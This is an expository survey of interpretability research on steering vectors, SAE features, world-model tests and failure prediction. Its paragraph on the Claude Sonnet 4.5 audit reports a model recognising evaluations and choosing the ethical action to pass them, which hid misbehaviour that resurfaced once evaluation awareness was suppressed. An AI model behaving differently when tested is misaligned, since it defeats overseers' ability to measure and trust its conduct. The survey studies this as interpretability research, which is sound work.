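Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* in 2025 to control traits of a model's character. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their procedure needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It automatically collects activations with and without the trait, then subtracts one average from the other. Engineers can subtract the resulting vector to suppress a trait that fine-tuning has introduced by accident, or monitor the trait by measuring activations along the vector without changing them. Later researchers made ten such vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality dimensions, and found that adding them together could control several traits at once.

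Anthropic used a similar vector when it audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a vector for awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the team had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

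The 8% has two possible explanations. The model may have stopped recognising the tests and behaved as it would in ordinary use, or the vector may have disturbed its behaviour in some other way, as the politeness vector did in the example. Google DeepMind calls this ambiguity a core difficulty of such projects. Researchers can check by subtracting unrelated vectors of the same size. A similar rise in misbehaviour would count against the first explanation.

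Steering also doesn't have to work as well in an audit as in a product. The auditors wanted to know whether they could trust a score of 0%, and a vector that only partly suppressed the model's awareness of tests was useful for that. A company that used it to control a deployed model would also have to know on which inputs the vector fails.

### Keeping regular expressions out of generated code

Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Sieve*, applied SAE steering to a problem that the company Benchify had run into. Benchify used a language model to write fuzz tests, which run a program on many varied inputs, and didn't want the tests to contain regular expressions, a notation for matching patterns in text. It had already tried better prompts and asking a second model to rewrite the answers. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at layers 8, 10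 and 12, using a billion tokens of Python code and related instructions. They used SAE features to detect when the model was about to write a regular expression and to steer it away from doing so.

The features did better than directions from probes trained on examples the researchers had put together. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks called this the first known use of SAEs on a problem that came up in practice. He said the features succeeded because it was hard to collect examples that isolated the use of regular expressions, and because the features had fewer side effects than the alternatives. The second reason surprised him more, because he expected a well-written instruction to be more precise than a vector. But the instructions in this task were so long that the model had trouble following all of them, and a prompt that fixed one problem tended to create another.

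Marks gave about a 30% chance that the researchers had been unlucky with the data for their probes. He also guessed that larger models would follow the instructions without such help. A commenter proposed the simpler method of searching the output for regular expressions and regenerating the offending code. This is a reasonable alternative because regular expressions are easy to spot in the text. Benchify did not put the steering system into production at the time because it was working on other parts of its product.

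### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compares steering methods on many concepts. The steered model has to follow an ordinary instruction, such as to write a poem, while working a concept like baseball into the answer. Another language model rates the answer from 0 to 2 for the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

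score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a model can't score well by mentioning baseball in every sentence if it doesn't write the requested poem.

| Method | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a fine-tuning method that learns changes to activations | 0.741 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 |
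| SAE feature | 0.165 |

Stronger steering made the models worse at following instructions, which helps explain the low scores. The comparison with prompting is somewhat unfair to steering, because developers train these models to follow prompts. But an engineer who wants poems about baseball can also write a prompt, and would need a reason to use steering instead.

The SAE score also depends on whether the features are labelled correctly. A feature labelled "baseball" that actually responds to scores and statistics will be a poor way to get poems about baseball, even if steering works perfectly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to correct for this. They ran posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange through Gemma 2, Google's open language model, and matched each feature to the tag whose posts most reliably activated it. They also chose a separate steering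 strength for each feature.

With these labels, SAE steering came close to AxBench's score for LoRA fine-tuning but still did worse than prompting. The gap to prompting mostly closed when only the concept was rated, so SAE steering fell short mainly in fluency and following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and doubt its value in production.

Their comparison with LoRA favors SAEs. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than it had in AxBench, possibly because the labels were simpler and easier for the model to follow. LoRA's score came from the original benchmark and might also have risen with the new labels. Their result about labels is more secure. They included a filter that measured each feature's effect on the output, and removing it made little difference. Features chosen only for what they responded to could usually produce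 the same concept when amplified.

Google DeepMind researchers predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable SAE features would hold up better on out-of-distribution inputs than an ordinary probe, but this turned out to be largely false. Results on unlearning were similarly poor, and for Sonnet 4.5, SAEs did no better than the vector from one pair of prompts. The DeepMind team concluded that a researcher who already knows what to look for should build a dataset for it. Sieve's results fit this advice, since its features had the advantage where a good dataset was hard to build.

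Features also depend on the SAE's training data. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, cite a refusal feature that researchers found in chat conversations but that did not carry over to web text. They warn that an edit based on a feature may fail in contexts unlike the SAE's training data. Karvonen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by training on code for a coding task, but engineers can't always predict the contexts in which a general-purpose model will be used.

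### Effects that vary or reverse

Averages like those in AxBench can hide large differences between inputs. Tan and colleagues measured the effect on each input separately, using 40 datasets about personas, sycophancy, truthfulness and similar behaviours. They defined a model's inclination towards a behaviour as the score (logit) of the answer that shows it minus the score of the other answer. They then varied λ from −1.5 to 1.5 and defined the input's *steerability* as the slope of the line relating inclination to λ. If the inclination goes from −2 to 1 to 4 as λ goes from −1 to 0 to 1, the steerability is 3. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the intended behaviour.

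Every behaviour had some inputs with a negative slope, and in several datasets almost half the inputs did. If half the inputs had a slope of 3 and the other half −1, the average would be 1, which would look like a modest success even though the vector had the wrong effect on half the inputs.

Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Some vectors worked better when the intended answer was labeled "A", others when it was labeled "B", and they tended to work better when the answer was "Yes". The researchers had balanced these labels in the data used to make the vectors, so the remedy from the politeness example did not work here. Much of the variation in many datasets remained unexplained.

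Tan and colleagues also changed the system prompt or the user's message to encourage or discourage the behaviour. Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually worked on the new ones too, but less well on average. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly on both sets of prompts. This is a problem for engineers, who mostly want steering to produce behaviour the model doesn't normally show.

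Tan and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B and found that the same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer in both. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis that follows up their work, cites this as evidence that steerability depends more on the dataset than on the model. A claim that a behaviour is steerable may therefore hold for another model even if the steering vector does not work there.

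### Whether the output depends on the direction

A direction can represent a concept accurately and still be useless for steering if nothing that affects the answer uses it. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested a quick way to check for such use by one component, the model's final output step. This step turns the last layer's residual stream into a score for every possible next token. The *logit lens* applies the same step to an earlier layer to see which token would score highest if the model stopped there. Billa used the share of prompts on which this token is correct to predict whether steering at that layer would work.

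The reasoning treats the output step C as approximately linear. If d is the steering vector,

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

so d helps a token only if C(d) gives that token a high score. Suppose the direction for a concept is (3, 0) and the output weights for "Paris" are (0, 2). The vector adds 3 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0 to the score for "Paris", however easily a probe can read the concept off the first number.

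Billa compared 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, on five models. The best early accuracy for a concept predicted the largest effect of steering, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Continents had a best accuracy of about 0.7, and steering towards one raised the probability of the target token by 0.77 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Concepts to do with odd and even numbers had a best accuracy below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01. In Gemma 2 2B, having the information was not enough for steering to work. Halfway through the model, a small neural network trained as a probe could recover most answers in five broader sets of prompts, but the logit lens recovered none, and steering there had no effect. Steering at layer 22 changed answers of "London" to "Paris".

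Such a flexible probe may have learned some of the answers itself. Early accuracy and the effect of steering also both rise in later layers, and when Billa controlled for depth, the correlation across layers fell to about 0.51. Across the five broader sets, early accuracy did not significantly predict which were easier to steer. The strong correlations appeared only with the carefully matched concepts.

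Steering can probably work in ways other than alignment with the output step. Tan and colleagues got their best results at layer 13 of Llama's 32 layers, well before the depth at which answers began to appear under the logit lens in Billa's main model. A vector added that early can change how the later layers process the rest of the prompt. Billa's test is most informative about edits to a single next word, and it doesn't identify the later components that produce a whole reply with a trait such as politeness.

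### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) made a more detailed edit in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They built a classifier on Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell from a biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it could succeed by recognising gender. The researchers wanted to remove this shortcut without labelled examples of male nurses or female professors.

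Subtracting the nurses' average activation from the professors' in the training biographies would give a steering vector that mixes profession with gender, the same kind of problem as (3, 2) in the politeness example. An engineer who suspected gender could make a cleaner vector from sentences about men and women with the same job, but Marks and colleagues wanted a method for cases in which nobody knows what the unwanted signal is.

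They estimated how much each SAE feature affected the classifier's accuracy by approximating the result of setting that feature to zero. This gave a circuit of 67 features. They looked at the text that activated each feature and the tokens it made more or less likely, and judged 55 features irrelevant to profession. One, for example, promoted language associated with women in biographies of women. They then set those 55 features to zero. In an optional last step, they retrained the edited classifier on the original biased data.

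The test set contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, accuracy for gender is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives the accuracy for profession in the worst-performing of the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
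| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 features removed, chosen by reading them | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Choosing features by reading them worked at least as well as choosing them with labels, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary. Marks and colleagues could interpret almost none of the neurons, and removing neurons chosen with balanced labels was much less effective than removing features.

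The researchers knew that gender was the problem when they judged the features, so the experiment is only partial evidence that the method would find a bias nobody suspected. It also used just one task and a very small model. Orgad and colleagues describe surgical fixes in general as "not yet fully practical".

Marks and colleagues chose which features to remove based on which ones influenced the classifier and what each one represented. They did not use the circuit's connections between features to make this choice. The procedure combines many function-level claims about individual directions with evidence that this classifier depends on those directions.

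### When a direction is enough

A direction alone seems to be enough to edit a broad property of the output, such as its topic or tone, when the engineer can measure the result, adjust the strength and accept some failures. The Sonnet 4.5 audit met these conditions. Persona vectors suit the same kind of use, although Tan and colleagues found that steering can have the opposite effect on some inputs, which is a reason to check individual inputs as well as the average. If a prompt can make the same change, the AxBench results suggest trying the prompt first.

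The engineer needs to know more when a vector must not affect a related concept. She can sometimes learn this by testing, without studying components. In the politeness example, she could detect the false endorsements by measuring how often the model agrees with false claims, then try other vectors until the problem went away. But she would have to think of that test first. If she knew that Q reads both politeness and agreement, she would know which side effect to look for.

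Some edits are meant to change only one use of a representation. Suppose an engineer wants to stop gender from influencing a model's predictions of people's professions but keep its pronouns correct. Removing the gender direction from the whole residual stream would affect both. Removing the features that Marks and colleagues chose might also affect both, since they tested only the classifier, not the language model's other abilities. To separate the two uses, she has to find the components that carry gender information to the profession prediction and edit what they read. The engineer in the previous section made the same kind of edit when she doubled S only where the final addition read it.

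## Predicting failures from abstract and detailed accounts

A researcher who has found the neuron that decides a word's gender may still not know whether it responds to gender or to profession. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined model that translates English into Spanish. Given "The doctor lost a stethoscope", the model has to choose a gender for the doctor, and it writes the masculine "El doctor". In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the researcher can read the neuron that causes this choice as a "doctor" neuron or as a "male" neuron. A "doctor" neuron would mean that the model guesses gender from profession, which is a bias, while a "male" neuron would mean that it expresses the gender of the person in the sentence, as a translator should.

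Both readings fit all the training data. If we assume that the model uses the feminine form whenever the neuron is inactive, their predictions differ only for new sentences, such as the two below.

| New sentence | If it is a "doctor" neuron | If it is a "male" neuron |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor lost her stethoscope | Active, wrong masculine form | Inactive, correct feminine form |
| The nurse lost his stethoscope | Inactive, wrong feminine form | Active, correct masculine form |

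Switching the neuron off would have the same effect under either reading, so knowing more exactly where the model makes the choice would not show which reading is right. She has to find out what the neuron responds to by testing it on sentences that have only one of the two properties.

Lee and colleagues hope researchers could also find such sentences by looking inside the model. Suppose nobody has thought of gender bias in translation. Someone who noticed that the model's directions for gender and profession overlap could write test sentences that break the usual pairing of the two, even if the training data contained no female doctors. This is only a proposal. The problem, they point out, is that there are several ways to measure overlap, such as the angle or the distance between two sets of directions, and each gives a different prediction about new inputs. In their assessment of current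 methods, they give SAEs and probes only a "maybe" for prediction.

Researchers have tried to predict failures in two ways. A *forecast* identifies the kinds of input a model will fail on, before anyone runs it on them. A *warning* is based on the model's activity while it processes one particular input. A forecast is more useful for deciding whether to release a model, while a warning may be enough for someone already using it.

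### What a board representation predicts

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues published a study of Othello-GPT, a transformer they had trained to predict the next move in the board game Othello from only the earlier moves. Its top prediction was nearly always legal, and probes could read the state of the board from its activations. When they changed the activations to encode a different board state, the model's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal in that state. This was good evidence for the function-level claim that the model represents the board and uses it to choose moves.

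Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2. They report up to 99% accuracy at recovering the board without supervision, and very similar board features in all seven models. They consider this much stronger evidence that such models learn the board. Their result makes the claim more general but doesn't show what happens when a game takes an unusual turn.

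Legal moves are weak evidence that a model keeps track of a game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) gives the example of a simplified Connect 4, where players can drop disks into any of seven columns that isn't full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, without using the state of the board, still makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

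Longer sequences of moves reveal more than single moves. Suppose two positions differ only in column 1, which has one free space in the first position and two in the second. The same single moves are legal in both, but playing column 1 twice is legal only in the second. A model that tracks the board should therefore accept that sequence in the second position and reject it in the first. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from formal language theory, guarantees that such a sequence exists for any two states that aren't equivalent.

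Vafa and colleagues turned this into two tests. The *distinction* test takes two histories that lead to different states and collects the shortest sequences that are legal after the first but not the second. Recall is the share of these sequences that the model also accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. The *compression* test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks that the model accepts the same continuations after both. The random Connect 4 program has a recall of 0 because it never treats two positions differently.

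They applied the tests to transformers trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan, written as lists of compass directions. They also tested two of Li's Othello models, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. They then introduced detours by replacing some of a model's moves with random legal ones. The last two columns show how often the model still completed a valid route or game.

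| Training data | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid, no detours | Valid, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Random taxi routes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |
| Championship Othello | 0.00 | 0.27 | 100% | 5% |
| Synthetic Othello | 0.98 | 1.00 | 100% | 97% |

Without detours, the four models look equally good. A probe on the model trained on shortest routes identified the current intersection 91% of the time. Anyone who concluded from this that the model represented its location would have expected it to recover from a wrong turn. Low recall coincided with failure in both settings. Compression was a less reliable guide, because the model trained on random routes failed the compression test for half the states but still handled detours easily. When the researchers drew the street map implied by that model's routes, it contained streets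 running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Adding errors at the same rate to correct routes gave a far more accurate map, so the model's errors did not look like occasional slips.

The claim that Othello-GPT represents the board was therefore a good forecast for the model trained on synthetic games but a bad one for the model trained on championship games. The two models had scored alike on the older tests, and a stricter test of behaviour distinguished them. That test requires no access to neurons or layers, so component detail was not the only way to improve on the original claim.

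### The same board, a different task

Even a model that tracks the board well enough to play may not use it for other tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by fine-tuning models on new tasks. For each task, they assigned every board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on a small sample of labeled games, and recorded its answers on other games. If the model uses the board, it should give the same answer to two games that reach the same board, and across many tasks its answers for different boards should often differ.

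They scored these two tendencies separately, on scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. Their Othello transformer scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike, while an untrained transformer that learned the labels from scratch scored 0.71. For telling different boards apart, they scored 0.62 and 0.84 respectively. Learning to play Othello had made the transformer no better at using the board on a new task, and worse at telling different boards apart. Four other architectures gained on the first measure, but all scored worse on the second.

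The reason seems to be that the models grouped boards by their legal next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one of them to draw the board, it often got tiles wrong, but its incorrect boards frequently had the same legal moves as the real ones. Models of every architecture gave more similar answers for different boards with the same legal moves than for boards with different legal moves.

This is compatible with the good result for the synthetic Othello model. The 2025 experiments used newly trained models and tested what a model carries over to a new task, not whether it can continue a game. The claim "It has a world model" correctly predicted legal play and, for one of Li's models, resistance to detours. It did not predict whether the model would use the board when asked to count tiles. The narrower claim that models group boards by their legal moves is still a function-level claim,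 but it does predict that they will do badly on tasks where boards with the same legal moves need different answers.

Vafa and colleagues got a more extreme result with a transformer of 109 million parameters. They trained it on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fit its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The transformer's predictions gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas did not include distance. A model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time. Nobody could have predicted the transformer's errors about force from the accuracy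 of its orbits alone.

### Adding by rules of thumb

If a model relies on separate rules of thumb, a researcher who knows them might be able to work out where they give the wrong answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) give one of the most detailed accounts of such rules. They studied how four language models, including Llama 3 8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in a single step.

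Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough to explain most of the model's performance. Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each neuron was active and matched 91% of them to a simple rule. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the score of every number in that range. Others respond to odd numbers, to numbers with a certain last digit, or to two identical numbers.

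An invented example with three rules shows how they could combine. Each active rule adds one point to each number it favours, and the model outputs the number with the most points.

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Between 130 and 160 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 178 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The correct answer, 158, wins. If the third rule misses this prompt, 158 ties with 168 and 178, and the model may be wrong by 10 or 20. In this small example, someone who knew which prompts the third rule missed would know exactly which subtractions were at risk. Someone who knew only that the model can subtract would have no reason to suspect any of them.

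The real rules passed a similar test when the researchers switched off their neurons. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where the rule applied, and by less on other prompts. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to a prompt was much more harmful than switching off the same number from rules that didn't. Knowing which neurons belonged to each rule therefore made it possible to predict how an intervention would affect particular prompts.

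It was much less successful with the model's ordinary mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more rule neurons applied to the prompts it got wrong, contrary to their initial suspicion that too few rules applied to those prompts. The total amount by which the rule neurons raised the correct answer's score was, on average, slightly higher for the prompts it got right. This suggests that the rules sometimes promote the right answer too weakly, but the difference is too small to predict which sums will fail.

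The total is also hard to use as a forecast. To calculate it, a researcher has to run the model on the prompt and know the correct answer, and by then she could just check what the model wrote. A forecast would require knowing in advance which prompts each neuron misses and how strongly the model favors the competing wrong answers. The study does support the broader expectation that a model built this way will make scattered errors that a proper algorithm would not. But the four models treat numbers such as 226 as a single token, and Nikankin and colleagues caution that models that read one digit at a time might work differently, so the expectation may not apply to them.

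### Checking whether the usual algorithm is running

Researchers can use an algorithm-level claim to predict failures without listing everything that might go wrong. If they know the intermediate variable a model computes when it succeeds, they can check whether it has computed that variable properly on a new input. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, call their version of this check *counterfactual simulation*. They start from an algorithm proposed in earlier research and use distributed alignment search to find where the model stores the algorithm's variable. For each new input, they copy the variable's value into runs on other inputs that the model is known to answer correctly, and measure how often the result is what the algorithm predicts.

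Network 1 from the first section shows why this can work. It stores S = a + b but cannot store a value above 10. Suppose the new input is (8, 7, 1) and the known one is (2, 3, 4). After the swap, the algorithm predicts 15 + 4 = 19 but the network gives 10 + 4 = 14, so the check flags a likely mistake. If the new input is (1, 7, 8) instead, both give 8 + 4 = 12 and the check flags nothing. Network 1 does get the first input wrong and the second right, and the experimenter can predict this without knowing about the storage limit.

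Huang and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, mainly with Llama 3 8B Instruct:

- Indirect object identification, the task of working out who received an object.
- PriceTag, which asks whether a price lies between two others.
- RAVEL, a test of factual recall.
- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.
- UnlearnHP, an instruction-following task.

They changed each task in two ways that should not affect how to solve it, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign or adding typing errors. They kept changes that made the model noticeably less accurate. The main alternatives were the model's own confidence in its answer and a probe trained to recognise correct answers from activations at the end of the prompt. The scores below are the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Where a method had several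 versions, the table gives the best version's score.

| Task | Confidence | Probe at end of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, original | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| PriceTag, new currency sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Indirect object, original | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Indirect object, names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MMLU, original | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
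| MMLU, added distraction | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

The probe performed best on the original PriceTag questions, and a developer who tested it only on those would have had no reason to expect trouble. When the currency sign was changed, its performance fell most of the way to chance. Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten altered settings and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods.

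Huang and colleagues also trained a probe on the activations where the model stores the algorithm's variable, which helps separate the value of knowing the location from the value of knowing the algorithm. With the new currency sign, this probe scored 0.69, somewhat better than the probe at the end of the prompt but well short of 0.86. On indirect objects with names from another language, it scored 0.81. Knowing the location helped, and most of the remaining gain came from using the algorithm to predict what a swap should do.

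The method is weaker when the algorithm is vague. MMLU covers subjects from abstract algebra to international law, so the researchers could specify only the multiple-choice format that its questions share. Simulation did slightly worse than confidence on the original questions, and Huang and colleagues say that causal methods do not outperform confidence on this task. They also found that a variable can pass the usual test of causal abstraction and still predict mistakes poorly. Some early layers had high interchange intervention accuracy, probably because the model easily computes the value there whether or not its final answer is right. In that case, the errors must come from a later step that the variable doesn't cover.

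Simulation also takes more compute than a probe, because each answer needs a separate run for every known input. It only flags inputs that someone has already given to the model, so a developer can't use it to find out which currency signs to worry about before she tries them.

### Familiar names and missing facts

Research on hallucination, in which a model invents facts, comes closer to predicting failures. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) used SAEs to find directions in Google's Gemma 2 models that respond to whether the model recognises a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. Steering along these directions could make a model refuse questions about names it recognised, or invent details about unfamiliar names when it would otherwise have declined to answer.

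Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to say it cannot answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model therefore declines when a name is completely unknown. The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact it was asked for. When Anthropic asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write.

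A tester who had only the function-level claim "it makes things up when it doesn't know the answer" would try the most obscure names she could find. If she knew the algorithm, in which recognising a name switches off a default refusal, she would try names that are well known for something other than what she asks about. She could make that prediction without locating the features in the particular model, but she would need to locate them to build a warning system.

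Neither study establishes how many everyday hallucinations have this cause. Steering experiments show that a direction can change whether a model refuses, but Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that this evidence covers only the conditions tested. In their example, a researcher who induces refusal by changing activations has not yet shown that she has found the model's refusal mechanism, or that the change will work against new attempts to bypass refusal. Similarly, before relying on the forecast, a tester would have to use new questions to compare how often the model invents answers about familiar and obscure names.

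### Proving how often a model is right

All the predictions so far could be wrong about the next input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask instead for a mathematical proof that a model's accuracy on a stated set of inputs is at least a given figure. Running the model on every input always provides such a proof and gives the exact accuracy, but a language model has far too many possible inputs for this. An account of the mechanism can shorten the proof by showing that many inputs don't need separate checks.

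For example, suppose a, b and c in Network 1 each range from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 inputs. The network is right whenever a + b is at most 10, and 45 of the 100 pairs (a, b) meet this condition, so its accuracy is 45%. An engineer who knows nothing about its parts has to run all 1,000 inputs to prove that figure.

Suppose she can show from the weights that the stored value depends only on a and b, and that the output depends only on the stored value and c. She can then check the two steps separately. The first step takes 100 checks, one for each pair of a and b. The second takes 90, one for each combination of the 9 stored values, from 2 to 10, and the 10 values of c. If she wants an even shorter proof, she can check the first step only for numbers up to 5 and count every other input as a possible failure.

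| Proof | Checks | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 1,000 | 45% |
| Both steps in full | 190 | 45% |
| Both steps, with a and b up to 5 | 115 | 25% |
| 115 whole inputs, no knowledge of the steps | 115 | At most 11.5% |

Knowing the steps shortened the exact proof to about a fifth of its length. With 115 checks, she could guarantee more than twice as much when she knew the steps.

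Gross and colleagues tried the approach on 151 small transformers trained to output the largest number in a short list. They wrote 102 proof strategies and compared the proofs by length and by how close their guarantees came to the models' real accuracy. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful account of the mechanism gave a tighter guarantee. The main obstacle was noise in the weights with no pattern they could describe. A proof has to allow for the worst-case error from each unexplained part, and these allowances add up through the model's calculation, even if the actual errors would mostly cancel.

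"It outputs the largest number" is the shortest description of these models, but it takes the most computation to prove because by itself it gives no reason to skip any input. An algorithm-level account shows which cases can be grouped together in the proof, and the same strategy can serve many models trained on the task. Each model's guarantee must still come from its own weights, and it concerns accuracy over a chosen set of inputs. A proof that network 1 is right at least 25% of the time doesn't identify (8, 7, 1) as a failure, because it also counts (1, 7, 8) as a possible failure, even though the network gets that input right.

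## What it takes to refute a claim about a model's internals

A wrong prediction counts against a claim only if the claim implied that prediction. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that a scientific statement about reality must be *falsifiable*, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be false. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) quote Popper at the start of *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* and argue that interpretability researchers rely too much on intuition and test too few falsifiable hypotheses.

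An abstract claim can be open to refutation even though it doesn't specify where to look. Some of the most abstract claims in the field have led to risky predictions, and some of the most detailed ones have proved very hard to contradict.

### Vague claims about neurons

Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen a hypothesis by rewriting an example three times. The example is about neurons that respond selectively to one feature, such as curves.

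| Grade | Hypothesis, in brief | What is wrong or right with it |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of a network's function | Nobody can say what result would contradict "foundation" |
| Weak | If selectivity matters, selective neurons exist | They might exist even if selectivity doesn't matter |
| Average | If the best accuracy requires selectivity, removing selective neurons lowers accuracy | An experiment could contradict it |
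| Strong | Removing curve neurons lowers accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity; if networks rely more on directions spread across neurons, removing those directions does more damage | Two rival hypotheses predict different results |

All four versions are about neurons, so naming a type of component did not make the first one testable. The versions differ in how many results they rule out. The strong version also accounts for the possibility that single neurons are the wrong unit.

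Research on real networks had given Leavitt and Morcos reasons to worry. *Saliency maps* highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that many saliency methods produced nearly the same maps after the researchers randomised the network's weights. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, often produced similar maps. Other researchers removed a well-known "sentiment neuron" from a language model and found that the model could still judge sentiment almost as well. Leavitt and Morcos had themselves trained image classifiers with a penalty on neurons that respond selectively to particular classes, and found that the networks largely did not need this selectivity.

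Lee and colleagues think causal and mechanistic research now does better, because it more often states hypotheses that an intervention could contradict. They still see faults in many claims about features. Changing one feature may affect several behaviours, the same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several features may appear to cause the same behaviour. Someone defending a claim can use any of these faults to explain away a failed test.

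### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. GPT-3 continues with "Polish".

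Xie and colleagues explain this by what a model has to do during training. Each document has an underlying theme or format, which they call a concept, and a model that infers the concept will predict the rest of the document better. A prompt full of examples lets it do the same:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over all possible concepts. Suppose there are only two, "name, then nationality" and "name, then occupation", and they start out equally likely. If each example is four times as probable under the nationality concept, then after two examples that concept is 16 times as likely as the other, a probability of about 94%. If "Polish" has a probability of 0.9 under the nationality concept and 0.1 under the other, the model should give "Polish" a probability of about 0.85.

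This is a function-level claim because it describes what the model computes without naming any parts. Xie and colleagues proved that such a model will converge on the right concept as the number of examples grows, if the concepts are distinct enough. The proof assumes that training documents come from hidden Markov models, which are simple generators that move between hidden states and produce a token at each step. It also assumes that the network has learned the distribution of documents perfectly. They then trained transformers and LSTMs on artificial documents of this kind. Both learned in context, and they were more accurate when given longer examples or more of them, as the theory predicts. By removing the shared concepts from the training data, the researchers also found that in-context learning depended on them.

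Artificial documents are a friendly setting for the theory. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, derived a test for ordinary language models. It applies to *exchangeable* data, for which the order of the observations carries no information, such as repeated flips of one coin. For such data, a Bayesian predictor must have the *martingale property*:

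p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

After n observations, the model must give the same forecast for the next observation as for any later one. In particular, updating on data it generates itself must not change its forecasts on average.

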